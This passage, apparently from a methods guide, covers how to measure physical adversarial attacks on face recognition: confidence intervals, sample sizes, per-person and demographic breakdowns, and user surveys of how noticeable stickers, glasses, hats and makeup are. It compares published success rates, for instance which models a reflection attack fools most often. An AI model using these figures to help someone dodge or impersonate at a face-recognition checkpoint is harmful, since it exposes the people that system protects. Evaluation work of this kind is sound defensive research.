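If the 200 photographs were independent, the standard error would be 3.2 percentage points, but it is 13.5. The photographs therefore carry about as much information as 12 independent trials.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Treat all 200 photographs as independent | 64% to 76% |
| Variance calculated by person | 44% to 96% |
| Wilson interval adjusted for clustering | 42% to 88% |

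The Wilson interval is a standard method for percentages, and it works better than a symmetrical interval when the rate is near 0% or 100%. The adjusted version uses the effective number of trials instead of the number of photographs. Fogliato and colleagues recommend this version after testing six methods on simulated data and on mugshots. In one simulation, two face-matching algorithms were equally accurate, but methods that handled the dependence poorly made one look worse than the other.

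### Resampling people

Resampling by person, a form of the bootstrap, estimates uncertainty without a formula for the variance. For a dodging test with ten people, a computer draws ten names at random and puts each name back before the next draw. It keeps all the photographs of each person drawn, counting them twice if the name came up twice, and calculates the success rate or the difference in success rate between two attacks. After at least 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

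Resampling individual photographs instead of people would be wrong, because nearly every resample would include every person and the results would barely show how much depends on who volunteered. When people are resampled, about 6.5 of the ten appear on average, and the result changes noticeably when someone like person 05 is missing.

Resampling cannot make up for a very small group. With three volunteers, there are only ten different combinations to draw, and the spread of the resampled averages is about 18% too small. With ten volunteers, it is about 5% too small. If an attack worked on every volunteer, every resample has a 100% success rate, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The adjusted Wilson interval avoids this problem.

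Impersonation needs a different bootstrap because each comparison involves two people. An older method resamples people and keeps every comparison that involves each one. Fogliato and colleagues show that its intervals for false matches are too narrow, because it resamples only one side of each comparison. They found that two other methods work better when error rates are not close to zero. The vertex bootstrap resamples people and keeps only the comparisons between those drawn. The double-or-nothing bootstrap randomly gives each person a weight of 0 or 2, then weights each comparison by the product of its two people's weights. Both methods suit a benchmark in which the same people serve as attackers and victims. If the two groups are separate, researchers can resample each independently.

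### Mixed-effects models

Paired gaps work well when everyone wears every attack in the same conditions. If some recordings fail or the numbers of photographs differ, a mixed-effects model can use the remaining data more efficiently. A simple version is

score = average + method + condition + person + (person × method) + remaining variation.

The method and condition terms are fixed differences the researchers want to measure. The person terms are random, meaning the model treats the volunteers as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much people vary. For impersonation, the model can have separate terms for attacker and victim.

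The person × method term lets the gap between two attacks vary from person to person, as it did in the PadvFace results, where it ranged from 0.00 to 0.17. With only a general person term, the model would have the same true gap for everyone, and hundreds of frames per person would make the interval for that gap far too narrow. A term for each video may also be necessary, because frames from the same video resemble each other more than frames from different videos of the same person.

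*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that such models, when they have one random term per cluster, also assume a single value for the variation between clusters, even if some clusters are much more uniform than others. It suggests comparing the result with a standard error calculated directly from the clustered data. For an attack benchmark, this would mean checking the model against the simple paired gaps. If the two disagree strongly, the model probably has the wrong terms. Fogliato and colleagues left mixed models out of their comparison because these are hard to fit to very large face datasets, but a test with thirty volunteers is small enough to fit them.

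### Planning the number of people

Researchers should first decide how small a gap they want to be able to detect. If s is the standard deviation of the gaps between people and d is the smallest gap that matters, a test has an 80% chance of detecting it with roughly

n = 7.85 × (s / d)² + 2

people. The number 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the added 2 is an approximate correction for small groups. With s = 0.048, as in the PadvFace dodging results, the formula gives the following numbers.

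| Smallest gap to detect | People who wear both attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 23 |
| 0.02 | 48 |
| 0.01 | 186 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many people. An estimate of s from ten people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.033 to 0.088, so detecting a gap of 0.03 could take between 12 and 70 people. A cautious plan would use a value of s near the top of that range, or set rules in advance for recruiting more people after a pilot. Some volunteers will also drop out if the test requires several visits.

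Comparing success rates takes more people than comparing scores, because success rates ignore how far each score is from the threshold. Suppose one attack works on 60% of people and another on 75%. In 20% of people only the second works, and in 5% only the first. If everyone tries both attacks, about 85 people give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With separate groups, the test needs about 152 people per attack, or 304 in total. Simulation can handle more complicated plans, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses it when results on the same test items are correlated.

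To estimate one attack's success rate to within 10 percentage points, a test needs about 96 people with one photograph each if the true rate is near 50%. Taking m photographs of each person multiplies that number by (1 + (m − 1)r) / m, where r is the correlation between results for the same person. With r = 0.5, five photographs each reduce it to 58 people and ten reduce it to 53, but no number of photographs can bring it below 48. Fogliato and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond 10 to 15 images per person. Some of their images of the same person were taken years apart, so returns should diminish sooner for frames from one short video.

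ISO/IEC also gives a Rule of 30 for rare errors. After 30 errors in independent trials, researchers can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. If an attack fails on about 10% of people, it takes about 300 people to observe 30 failures. The 90% confidence range for the failure rate would then be about 7% to 13%.

Studies usually have too few volunteers to check a strict threshold. Thirty people can form 435 different pairs, but only 15 pairs in which nobody appears twice. If none of those 15 pairs matched by mistake, the true false match rate could still be as high as about 18%. Comparing all 435 pairs gives a better estimate despite the overlap. But even if all the pairs were independent, finding no false matches would only show that the rate is probably below about 0.7%. Researchers therefore need a much larger set of ordinary faces to set a threshold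 for a false match rate of 0.1%.

A benchmark with many attacks must also account for the number of comparisons. With five attacks there are ten pairs to compare, and if all five were equally good and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one pair appeared to differ at the 5% level. Holm's method, which *evalci* offers, tests the smallest of the ten p-values against 0.05/10, the next against 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, but detecting the same gap requires more people.

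## Grouping results by person, condition and population

A benchmark produces thousands of scores, but a paper usually prints only a few averages, so readers can't group the results differently. If the benchmark publishes one record for each trial, readers can select the trials in dim light to assess a night entrance, or check whether a few people account for most of an average.

### One record per trial

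A useful record has the following fields.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| People | A code for the attacker and one for the person in the reference image |
| Attack | Method, object, strength, print and fitting number, or type of control |
| Session | Date, video and frame number |
| Pose | Measured head angles and requested expression |
| Scene | Light level, direction and colour, and the background |
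| Camera | Model, distance and exposure settings |
| Recognition | Model and version, whether it found a face, similarity score and best-matching person |
| Demographics | Age, sex, skin tone and other traits that the test plan names |

The record should hold the similarity score instead of only "success" or "failure", so that readers can apply their own threshold. It should also hold the video number, so that they can group frames from the same video when they calculate intervals. Trials in which the software found no face should stay in the file, because leaving them out can change a ranking.

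Reporting which person matched best shows whether an attack impersonated the chosen victim or matched someone uninvolved. In Fitzsimmons and Czajka's reflection test, most of the frames that ArcFace accepted matched uninvolved people.

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, several participants reported that they could not unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing a painted pattern. These reports can't be turned into a success rate without a record of how many people tried, how often, with which patterns, and how often their phones rejected them without paint.

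The next table shows eight invented trials in which two people wear the same dodging sticker. The threshold is 0.40.

| Trial | Person | Head | Light | Bare-face score | Score with sticker | Dodged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Straight | Bright | 0.82 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 2 | A | Straight | Dim | 0.74 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 3 | A | Turned | Bright | 0.66 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 4 | A | Turned | Dim | 0.55 | 0.29 | Yes |
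| 5 | B | Straight | Bright | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
| 6 | B | Straight | Dim | 0.71 | 0.47 | No |
| 7 | B | Turned | Bright | 0.58 | 0.44 | No |
| 8 | B | Turned | Dim | 0.39 | 0.36 | Yes |

The overall success rate is 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. Here are the same trials regrouped in two ways.

| Grouped by | Group | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Bright | 2 of 4 |
| Light | Dim | 3 of 4 |
| Person | A | 4 of 4 |
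| Person | B | 1 of 4 |

The attack seems to work moderately well in all lighting when the results are grouped by light, but grouping them by person suggests that it always works for A and rarely for B. Even B's single success is doubtful, because the system also failed to recognise B's bare face in that pose and light.

### Four ways to summarise the groups

Suppose group g has n_g trials and k_g successes, so its success rate is p_g = k_g / n_g. With G groups, there are four common summaries:

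- The pooled average is (k_1 + … + k_G) / (n_1 + … + n_G). Every trial counts equally, so large groups dominate.
- The average of group averages is (p_1 + … + p_G) / G. Every group counts equally, however few trials it has.
- The worst group is the one with the most worrying success rate. For the owner of a door that is the highest rate, but for someone who relies on a dodging attack for privacy it is the lowest.
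- The share of people fooled at least once is the share of attackers for whom the attack worked in at least one trial. It tends to rise with the number of attempts.

The first two can differ a lot. In the simulator of *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, GenAP's patterned glasses had these impersonation success rates against ArcFace, with faces from LFW and full access to the model:

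| What varied | Images per person | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 30 | 86.39% |
| Yaw | 30 | 99.03% |
| Light | 20 | 99.33% |
| All three together | 108 | 68.68% |

GenAP scores 88.4% if the four types of condition count equally and 79.6% if every image counts equally. The second score is lower because the mixed conditions supply 108 of the 188 images, which raises their weight from 25% to 57%. Neither weighting reflects how often people turn their heads at a real door. The door's owner could use trial records to estimate how often each condition occurs and weight the results to match.

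The percentages also suggest that the paper miscounts its images slightly. Pitch runs from −15° to 15° in steps of 1°, which gives 31 angles counting both ends, and light runs from −60° to 60° in steps of 6°, which gives 21. The paper states 30 and 20. But its pitch result for MIM, 75.65%, equals 2,345 out of 3,100, and no whole number out of 3,000 rounds to that percentage. The light results also fit 21 images. The correction only raises GenAP's pooled average to 79.7%, but trial records would have shown the exact counts.

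These denominators also imply 100 people from LFW, which is enough to work out the fourth summary. If one of the 100 had never matched the victim under varied light, the success rate could not have exceeded 99%. It was 99.33%, so GenAP worked at least once for everyone. The 68.68% rate under mixed conditions is less clear, because it could mean that the glasses always worked for about 69 people and never for the rest, or that they worked about two thirds of the time for all 100.

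Fitzsimmons and Czajka report results for both frames and videos, with one video per person, so readers can distinguish these cases. The last column below divides the frame result by the video result, which gives the approximate share of frames accepted among people for whom the attack worked at all. The false match rate is 5%.

| Model | Frames accepted | People fooled at least once | Frames accepted among those people |
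|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 32.75% | 99 of 100 | 33% |
| VGG-Face | 26.70% | 93 of 100 | 29% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 27 of 100 | 34% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 27 of 100 | 31% |
| MagFace | 0.55% | 9 of 100 | 6% |

The attack's success rate per frame was about four times as high against ArcFace as against AdaFace, mainly because it worked for more people. Among the people for whom it worked at all, it succeeded in about a third of the frames on either model. The videos step through ten strengths of reflection, so the successful frames may be mostly those with the strongest reflections. Recording the strength for each frame would make it possible to check this.

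### Two hats and several winners

In the same simulator, AdvHat and Face3DAdv each designed hat patterns with full access to CosFace. The first four rows below are published results, and the rest follow from them.

| Summary | AdvHat | Face3DAdv |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 63.1% | **75.3%** |
| Yaw | **84.5%** | 81.0% |
| Light | **89.8%** | 80.0% |
| All three together | 39.4% | **56.5%** |
| Single variations, conditions count equally | **79.1%** | 78.8% |
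| Single variations, images count equally | 77.8% | **78.6%** |
| All four, conditions count equally | 69.2% | **73.2%** |
| All four, images count equally | 55.8% | **65.9%** |
| Lowest condition | 39.4% | **56.5%** |
| Highest condition | **89.8%** | 81.0% |

The paper reports that its method, Face3DAdv, "consistently obtains better performance" in its comparison on hats and respirators. It does so in 22 of the 24 combinations of object, model and condition. The exceptions are the yaw and light conditions for hats on CosFace. A reader guarding a well-aligned turnstile under changing daylight would care most about those two and would conclude that AdvHat is the greater threat.

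For most other purposes, the case for ranking Face3DAdv first is stronger. AdvHat leads by 0.4 points when the three single variations count equally, but Face3DAdv leads by 17 points when pose and light vary together. Face3DAdv therefore scores higher overall if the mixed conditions get more than about 2% of the total weight and the single variations split the rest equally. A real person's pose and lighting usually change together, so a much higher weight for the mixed conditions seems reasonable.

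### When every group disagrees with the total

The hats' ranking depends on the condition. One attack can also outperform another in every condition and still do worse overall, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose a laboratory tests a sticker and a pair of glasses 100 times each. The glasses keep slipping when people turn their heads, so most usable photographs of the glasses show people facing the camera.

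| Pose | Sticker | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Head turned | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All photographs | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

The sticker does better than the glasses by 10 points in each pose but worse by 20 points overall, because it was tested in the harder pose four times as often. Averaging the results for the two poses with equal weight gives 65% for the sticker and 55% for the glasses, which matches the ranking within each pose.

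A reversal of this kind can't happen if both attacks have the same mix of conditions. Let w_g be the share of trials in group g. The overall gap between attacks A and B is then

w_1(p_1A − p_1B) + … + w_G(p_GA − p_GB),

so if A leads in every group, every term is positive and A also leads in total.

A balanced benchmark can become unbalanced when trials are excluded. If the software finds no face in many side views of one attack and researchers drop those frames, mostly frontal frames remain for that attack. Counting only people whom the system recognised before the attack can also unbalance the groups. Researchers should therefore publish the number of planned, completed and excluded trials in each group.

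Groups should also not depend on anything the attack changes. For example, a sticker may lower the automatic image-quality score of the attacked photograph, so the "low quality" group would contain different scenes for different attacks. Grouping by the quality of the matching bare-face photograph would be safer.

### Differences between demographic groups

Some evidence suggests that attacks work better on certain groups of people, though most of it comes from altered image files. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi, 2025) tested nine recognition models on pictures of 1,000 celebrities. Covering the 1% of pixels that mattered most for recognising each person lowered the similarity score by 0.125 for women and 0.104 for men. Covering pixels at random positions lowered it by only 0.029 on average, so the choice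 of position mattered far more than sex.

Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems*, found that models place faces from the same demographic group close together in embedding space. They also found that this clustering makes obfuscation, which alters pictures to prevent recognition, less useful to people in minority groups.

The success of an impersonation attack depends on who is impersonating whom. In *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (2020), digital attacks succeeded in 25.65% of cases when attacker and victim shared the same sex, skin colour and age group, compared with 10.4% overall at the same limit on changes to the image. With a looser limit, about 32% of attacks succeeded when the two differed in skin colour, and about 40% when they differed in sex or age group. A benchmark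 therefore needs demographic data on victims as well as attackers. If a laboratory assigned mostly male victims to both female and male attackers, the attack could look weaker for women simply because of the pairing.

For the related task of age verification, *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested seven models on pictures of children with digitally drawn makeup and facial hair. The models classified whether each child was at least 13. The flip rate counts only children whom the model had correctly classified as under 13 before the change. Eye makeup flipped 4.8% of these decisions for girls and 2.4% for boys, while lipstick flipped 10.2% for girls and 7.8% for boys. Drawn stubble had a larger effect on the results for Indian children than for other groups.

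None of these studies tests a worn object against a face matcher. Fitzsimmons and Czajka did use a physical set-up, and they chose 100 faces that were diverse in sex, age and race. They conclude that the reflection attack works whatever the person's biometric characteristics, but they give no results by group. A diverse sample makes the average more representative, but the average can't show whether the attack works equally well on each group. On AdaFace, the attack worked for 27 people and failed for 73, and we can't tell whether the 27 had anything in common.

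### Separating the attack from ordinary errors

Even without an attack, face recognition makes mistakes at different rates for different groups. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend strongly on photography. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and if nobody adjusts it for very tall or short people, it photographs their faces at an angle. False match rates can differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, because a model may give generally higher scores to pairs of different people from one group, perhaps after being trained on too few of them.

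False match rates differ much more between demographic groups than missed match rates do. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes 2022 results in which NIST divided the error rate of each model's worst group by the geometric mean over all groups. The ratio was nearly always between 1 and 2 for missed matches, but ranged from about 6 to over 300 for false matches. Ordinary errors are therefore especially likely to distort comparisons of impersonation attacks between demographic groups.

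A system can't correct for this by itself. As NIST explains in its slides on identification, the system normally uses one fixed threshold because it can't adjust to whoever is in the photograph.

Subtracting each group's control error rate from its error rate under attack partly corrects for differences between groups that exist without the attack. Suppose a system fails to recognise 20% of bare faces in group A and 5% in group B, and a sticker raises these figures to 60% and 45%. The sticker added 40 percentage points in both groups, even though the error rate under attack is higher in group A.

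Subtracting the control error rate is not enough if one group's scores sit closer to the threshold. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.70 with a bare face, everyone in group B scores 0.55, and a sticker lowers every score by 0.20. At a threshold of 0.40, the system recognises all the bare faces, so the control error rate is zero in both groups. With the sticker, group A scores 0.50 and is still recognised, but group B scores 0.35 and is not. The attack succeeds on 0% of group A and 100% of group B, although it lowered everyone's score by the same amount.

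The flip rate of Sarridis and colleagues has this limitation too, since a child's result is easier to flip when the estimated age was already close to 13. A benchmark should report each group's error rate without the attack, its error rate with the attack, and its average change in score. The second figure shows what would happen to people at a real door. The third helps show whether the attack itself affects the groups differently.

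An analyst can also use a large set of ordinary faces to choose a separate threshold for each group, so that every group has the same false match rate, and then recalculate the success rates from the trial records. If the gap between groups disappears, it probably came from the shared threshold rather than from the sticker.

### What ISO/IEC 19795-10 asks for

ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024) sets rules for measuring how recognition errors, failed enrolments and similar problems differ between demographic groups. It does not cover attack success, but most of its rules would suit an attack benchmark. ISO already lists the standard as due for revision, so it is likely to change.

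Before the test, testers must write a plan that names the demographic variables and groups, the measures, the size of difference that matters, the number of people, and the acceptable risks of false and missed findings. The plan should also describe the statistical tests.

ISO advises against working out someone's group from the face image being tested. If a lens distorts a face, for example, the distortion could affect both the estimated group and the similarity score, and create a false link between them. Testers should collect group information when they take the photographs. For sex, the standard accepts self-report or DNA analysis.

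For two groups, the standard expresses a gap as a difference or a ratio. Missed-match rates of 10% and 20% differ by 10 percentage points, or by a factor of 2. For attacks, the ratio depends on whether it compares success rates or failure rates. If an attack succeeds on 95% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of success rates is 1.06, but the ratio of failure rates is 2. A benchmark should report the rates next to any ratio.

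One way to compare more than two groups is to divide the largest success rate by the geometric mean of all the rates. With success rates of 20%, 40% and 80%, the geometric mean is (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8)^(1/3) = 0.4, so the result is 2. This fails if an attack never works in one group, because the geometric mean is then zero. Another option is the Gini coefficient, which rises as the rates become more unequal. The standard sets no limit on how large a difference is acceptable and gives no method for finding its cause.

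Skin lightness and age are continuous, so a record can store measured values instead of broad categories. Mixed categories are hard to interpret. *FIDA* (2026) tested a backdoor, an attack that plants a hidden trigger in a model, and found uneven results across five race groups. One group, "Other", combines people of many backgrounds, so its result does not describe any of them well.

Hair and clothing may matter more than demographics. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) describes a spoof-detection test in which the rate of false alarms on genuine users differed by up to 6% between the sexes, but by up to 30% between people with and without a fringe. ISO also mentions hairstyles, makeup and eyewear as relevant but gives no specific rules for them. For tests of a forehead sticker, an obvious addition would be a field recording whether hair covers the forehead.

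### Limits on free regrouping

Published records make it easy to find patterns that are due to chance. Dividing 30 volunteers by two sexes, three age bands and three skin tones gives 18 groups, with fewer than two people in each on average. Even a group of five is too small to estimate a success rate precisely. If an attack works on four of five people in one group and two of five in another, the rates are 80% and 40%, but the 95% confidence intervals are about 28% to 99% and 5% to 85%.

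*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) altered pictures of ten celebrities so that AI models would mistake them for one another. The success rate was 62% within the white group and within the South Asian group, but no higher than 29% for any pairing that involved a Black celebrity. The ten included three white, three Black and two South Asian celebrities, so the South Asian figure comes from a single pair of people. The paper warns that the racial groups are too small for statistical conclusions, and that pose, angle and composition may explain the differences.

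The number of possible groupings adds to the risk of false findings. Six fields, used one at a time or in pairs, give 21 groupings. With one independent comparison per grouping and no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding would be 66%. Holm's method can correct for this, but only if the researchers count every comparison they tried.

Comparisons are hard to count when people choose groups after seeing the results. An analyst who tries every possible age boundary and reports the one with the largest gap has made dozens of comparisons but published only one. The organisers should publish the main groups and averaging rule before the test, and label all later groupings as exploratory. If an exploratory result seems important, they can test it on new volunteers. They could also release the records of half the volunteers first and keep the rest to check whatever readers find.

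Small groups can also borrow strength from the others. Instead of taking each group's average at face value, a statistical model moves it towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group is small:

adjusted average = overall average + B × (group average − overall average),

where B = τ² / (τ² + SE²). Here τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between groups, and SE is the standard error of this group's average.

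Suppose a sticker lowers scores by 0.50 overall and by 0.62 in one group. Within a group, the drop has a standard deviation of 0.10 across people, and τ is 0.03. If the group has four people, SE is 0.05, B is 0.26 and the adjusted drop is 0.53. If it has 40 people, SE is 0.016, B is 0.78 and the adjusted drop is 0.59. The same observed result gets much more weight in the larger group. A mixed-effects model makes this adjustment automatically if it includes a random term for the group.

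If a small group really is much more vulnerable than the rest, the adjustment will understate its risk. τ is also hard to estimate with only three or four groups. The benchmark should therefore publish the raw rate, the number of people and the interval beside each adjusted figure. When a group matters enough to need its own result, it is better to recruit more people from it.

Detailed records can also identify volunteers. If only one woman over 65 took part, her age and sex are enough to pick out all her trials. The organisers can publish broad age bands and keep exact values on a server that returns results only for groups above a minimum size. This mainly prevents regroupings with too few people to support a conclusion.

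## What user surveys can and cannot show

Some researchers test attacks on recognition systems and also ask people whether an attack looks natural or goes unnoticed, and how serious a threat it poses. They sometimes treat a favourable answer to either question as a sign that the attack itself is good.

User surveys are the right way to find out whether a pattern looks odd, because that depends on human perception. They are less suited to measuring a threat, which also depends on facts that respondents may not know, such as how often the attack works. They cannot show whether a recognition system makes a mistake. Wang and colleagues name natural appearance as a challenge for physical attacks, but the performance measures they list, such as success rate, similarity and number of queries, are all measured on the recognition system.

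### Whether people notice an attack

An, Yao and colleagues designed makeup in *ImU* that makes the wearer match a chosen person. They argue that everyday makeup looks less suspicious at a security check than patterned glasses, and asked 240 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to compare the two. The only result they report, in a footnote, is that "about 70% more users" found the glasses more noticeable.

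If everyone had to choose one or the other, this could mean 151 people against 89, or 204 against 36. The paper gives neither the wording of the question nor the number of pictures. If all 240 people judged the same two pictures, the survey would be good evidence about those pictures but weak evidence about makeup and glasses in general.

In one of the paper's digital tests, where anyone known to the system could be the victim, the glasses succeeded in 51% of cases on average, compared with 44% for the makeup. An and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra constraints that keep the makeup looking natural.

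Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) describe their survey in more detail in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. They tested four digital attacks that slightly change the pixels of a face photograph. For every attack and strength, each of 110 paid workers saw ten faces and answered "altered", "not altered" or "could not tell". Eleven workers judged every picture, and the majority answer counted. The table shows the results at the highest strength that all four attacks shared. DSSIM is an automatic measure of how much two images differ.

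| Attack | Attack success | Pictures judged correctly | Average DSSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 99.8% | 54% | 0.033 |
| NES | 99.8% | 60% | 0.025 |
| SimBA | 97.8% | 59% | 0.016 |
| Square | 99.8% | 97% | 0.059 |

Three attacks fooled the model equally often, but viewers almost always spotted one of them and did little better than guessing on another. Success rate and noticeability are therefore poor predictors of each other.

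Because the percentages are based on majority votes, they do not show how often one person would notice an attack. If each of 11 workers independently had a 60% chance of being right about a picture, the majority would be right about 75% of the time. Workers could also answer "could not tell", so it is unclear what score a guesser would get. This makes the scores below 50% that some attacks received harder to interpret.

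### Whether an attack looks natural

The largest study of physical attacks is about cars. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, rendered 2,688 pictures of a car in a driving simulator. The car carried one of five attack patterns, an ordinary painted design or no design. The viewing angle, distance, light and background also varied. The 126 participants, recruited on a university campus, looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then rated it from 1 to 5.

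The plain car scored 3.93 on average, and the most natural-looking attack scored 2.77. This comparison is useful because attack papers often don't include an unaltered object. Of 20 papers that claimed their physical attacks looked natural or inconspicuous, Li and colleagues found that 11 had not tested the claim and only five had asked people. These counts may be slightly off, because their table lists no such test for the second spectacles design by Sharif and colleagues, which it dates to 2019, while *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) includes that work among studies that used human raters.

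Viewers disagreed a lot. The intraclass correlation, here the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between pictures, was only 0.22. It rose to 0.34 after the researchers removed the least consistent ratings, as one would expect from removing disagreement. Averages are more dependable. If 0.34 applies to single ratings, the average of ten has a reliability of 10 × 0.34 / (1 + 9 × 0.34), or about 0.84. The study's averages can therefore be used to compare patterns reasonably well, but not to predict what a particular viewer will think.

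### How serious a threat seems

The AdvColor study by Cao and colleagues asked people in industry, mostly engineers who develop or test algorithms, about the threat from different attacks. The text reports 40 respondents, but the table of ages and jobs adds up to 50, and results such as 96% and 24% are possible with 50 people but not with 40.

The respondents compared attacks that make tiny pixel changes with more visible ones, such as patches and coloured light. 78% thought the visible attacks were more harmful, and 98% thought they were easier to carry out. They rated AdvColor, which shines coloured light on a printed portrait, as the most harmful, the most noticeable and the easiest to carry out. Cao and colleagues conclude that people in industry worry more about cheap, simple attacks than about invisible ones.

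The survey is reasonable evidence of what these respondents worry about, but it is not independent evidence that AdvColor works, because the researchers described each attack and its performance before asking the questions. The respondents did not test any systems themselves.

Researchers can still use a survey like this to learn things they cannot measure with a camera. All respondents said that low equipment cost matters when they assess a threat, and over 90% mentioned simple equipment and quick mass production. They also described the likely damage, such as financial losses and customers leaving. A company could use such answers to decide which attacks to test first.

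### How much the answers depend on the survey

The wording of a survey question can change which pictures rank as most natural. In *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World*, Li, Zhang and colleagues report a small study in which 28 people compared ten pictures in pairs. Half chose the picture that would look more natural on a car, and their favourites were a cat, a dog and the cartoon character Pikachu. The other half chose the picture that looked more natural by itself, and their favourites were a flower, a bird and the cat. In the main study, participants judged whether a scene was "natural and beautiful", so an ugly but ordinary car could have received a low score.

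The AdvColor survey has a similar problem, because one question about the threat to business seems to have combined two subjects in its answers. 24% of respondents considered the impact significant and defences urgent, 50% said customers had already reported problems, and 26% had seen none but were not optimistic. Someone who had received complaints and considered the impact significant may have had to choose between the first two answers. The customers' reports were about visible attacks according to the main text, but about adversarial attacks in general according to the appendix.

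Answers also depend on the other images in the survey. Fazlija and colleagues tested six digital attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals. They recruited 346 people, with a separate group for each attack. Each person rated 50 altered and 50 real photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The table also includes ratings by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a combined score from eight automatic measures, where higher scores mean better image quality.

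| Attack | Fooled the target model | People, altered images | People, real images | GPT-4o, altered images | Automatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 17 |
| SemanticAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | −0.91 | 21 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | −0.63 | 11 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | −1.51 | 21 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | −1.41 | 19 |
| NCF | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | −1.50 | 31 |

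The real photographs came from the same collection each time, but their average rating ranged from 0.59 to 1.03. They scored lowest when shown with AdvPP images, whose changes were the hardest to see, probably because viewers became suspicious of every image. Next to NCF's crude recolouring, real photographs looked obviously real. The viewers also differed, so the accompanying images may not explain the whole gap.

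Surveys can reach very different conclusions about the same attack. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) showed 598 workers pairs of real and altered images for three seconds and asked which was realistic. The workers chose the cAdv image 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the 2025 study, people rated cAdv images as clearly modified. That study used different images and a model trained to resist attacks, which may have forced cAdv to make stronger changes. Both results could be correct, so quoting only one would be misleading.

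Even within one study, results can vary unexpectedly between groups of pictures. In the survey by Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues, viewers correctly judged 71% of pictures for the weakest version of the Square attack, 60% for the next and 95% for the one after that. A stronger attack should not be harder to see, but with 100 pictures per version, the drop from 71% to 60% could easily be chance.

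### Photographs and forewarned viewers

None of these studies shows how a guard would react to a live person. A still picture fixes the view, and the choice of view can change which pattern ranks as more natural. In the car study, the UPC pattern looked more natural overall than AdvCam, but AdvCam looked more natural from some angles and from 10 metres away. A guard sees a person from several angles and can ask questions or ask the person to remove their glasses, but the guard may also be tired or busy. None of the studies compared ratings of photographs with reactions to the same people in person, so we don't know which effect is larger.

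The participants also knew that something might be wrong. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues first showed them an obvious example of an attacked face. Fazlija and colleagues explained common image changes and rejected people who failed a practice test. This ensured that the participants understood the task, but it also trained them to look for alterations. People who are not looking for anything would probably notice less, so the results may overestimate what a passer-by would notice. They could be closer to what a trained guard would notice.

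Each new physical attack needs a new survey, but testing it already requires new photographs of volunteers. Surveys can also be cheap and quick to repeat. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that 50 usable participants cost about £215. Li and colleagues propose a protocol of ten fixed views per attack, and the 11 people they tried it with took about five minutes each. However, a new group of people may score the same picture differently, whereas a fixed recognition model gives it the same score every time. If one group gives an attack 2.8 and another group gives a second attack 3.0, this does not show that the second attack looks more natural.

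### Why image measures are a poor replacement

Noticeability matters where a guard is present, because a bright pattern that fools the camera perfectly is of little use if the guard stops everyone who wears it. AdvColor's argument that visibility matters little applies to unattended doors.

Some papers try to measure noticeability automatically with the structural similarity index (SSIM). For two matching patches of the original and altered images, x and y, it is

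SSIM = (2μ_xμ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)],

where μ is average brightness, σ² is the variation in brightness, σ_xy measures how far the two patches vary together, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Identical patches score 1. DSSIM turns this similarity into a difference. LPIPS, another common measure, compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images.

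None of these measures reflects what people expect to see. A slight turn of the head changes more pixels than a small, strange symbol on the cheek, but only the symbol looks suspicious. Photographs of a volunteer with and without an attack are hard to compare using SSIM, because any movement between shots also affects the score.

The evidence against these measures is fairly consistent. In the face survey, Bandits had twice the DSSIM of SimBA, yet viewers were slightly worse at spotting its altered pictures. For the rendered cars, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for SSIM and about 0.1 for LPIPS, where 1 means identical rankings. On 504 photographs of a toy car with printed patterns, the correlation was 0.36 for SSIM and −0.27 for LPIPS. In the ImageNet study, the automatic measures together gave NCF the highest score, although people found it the least convincing.

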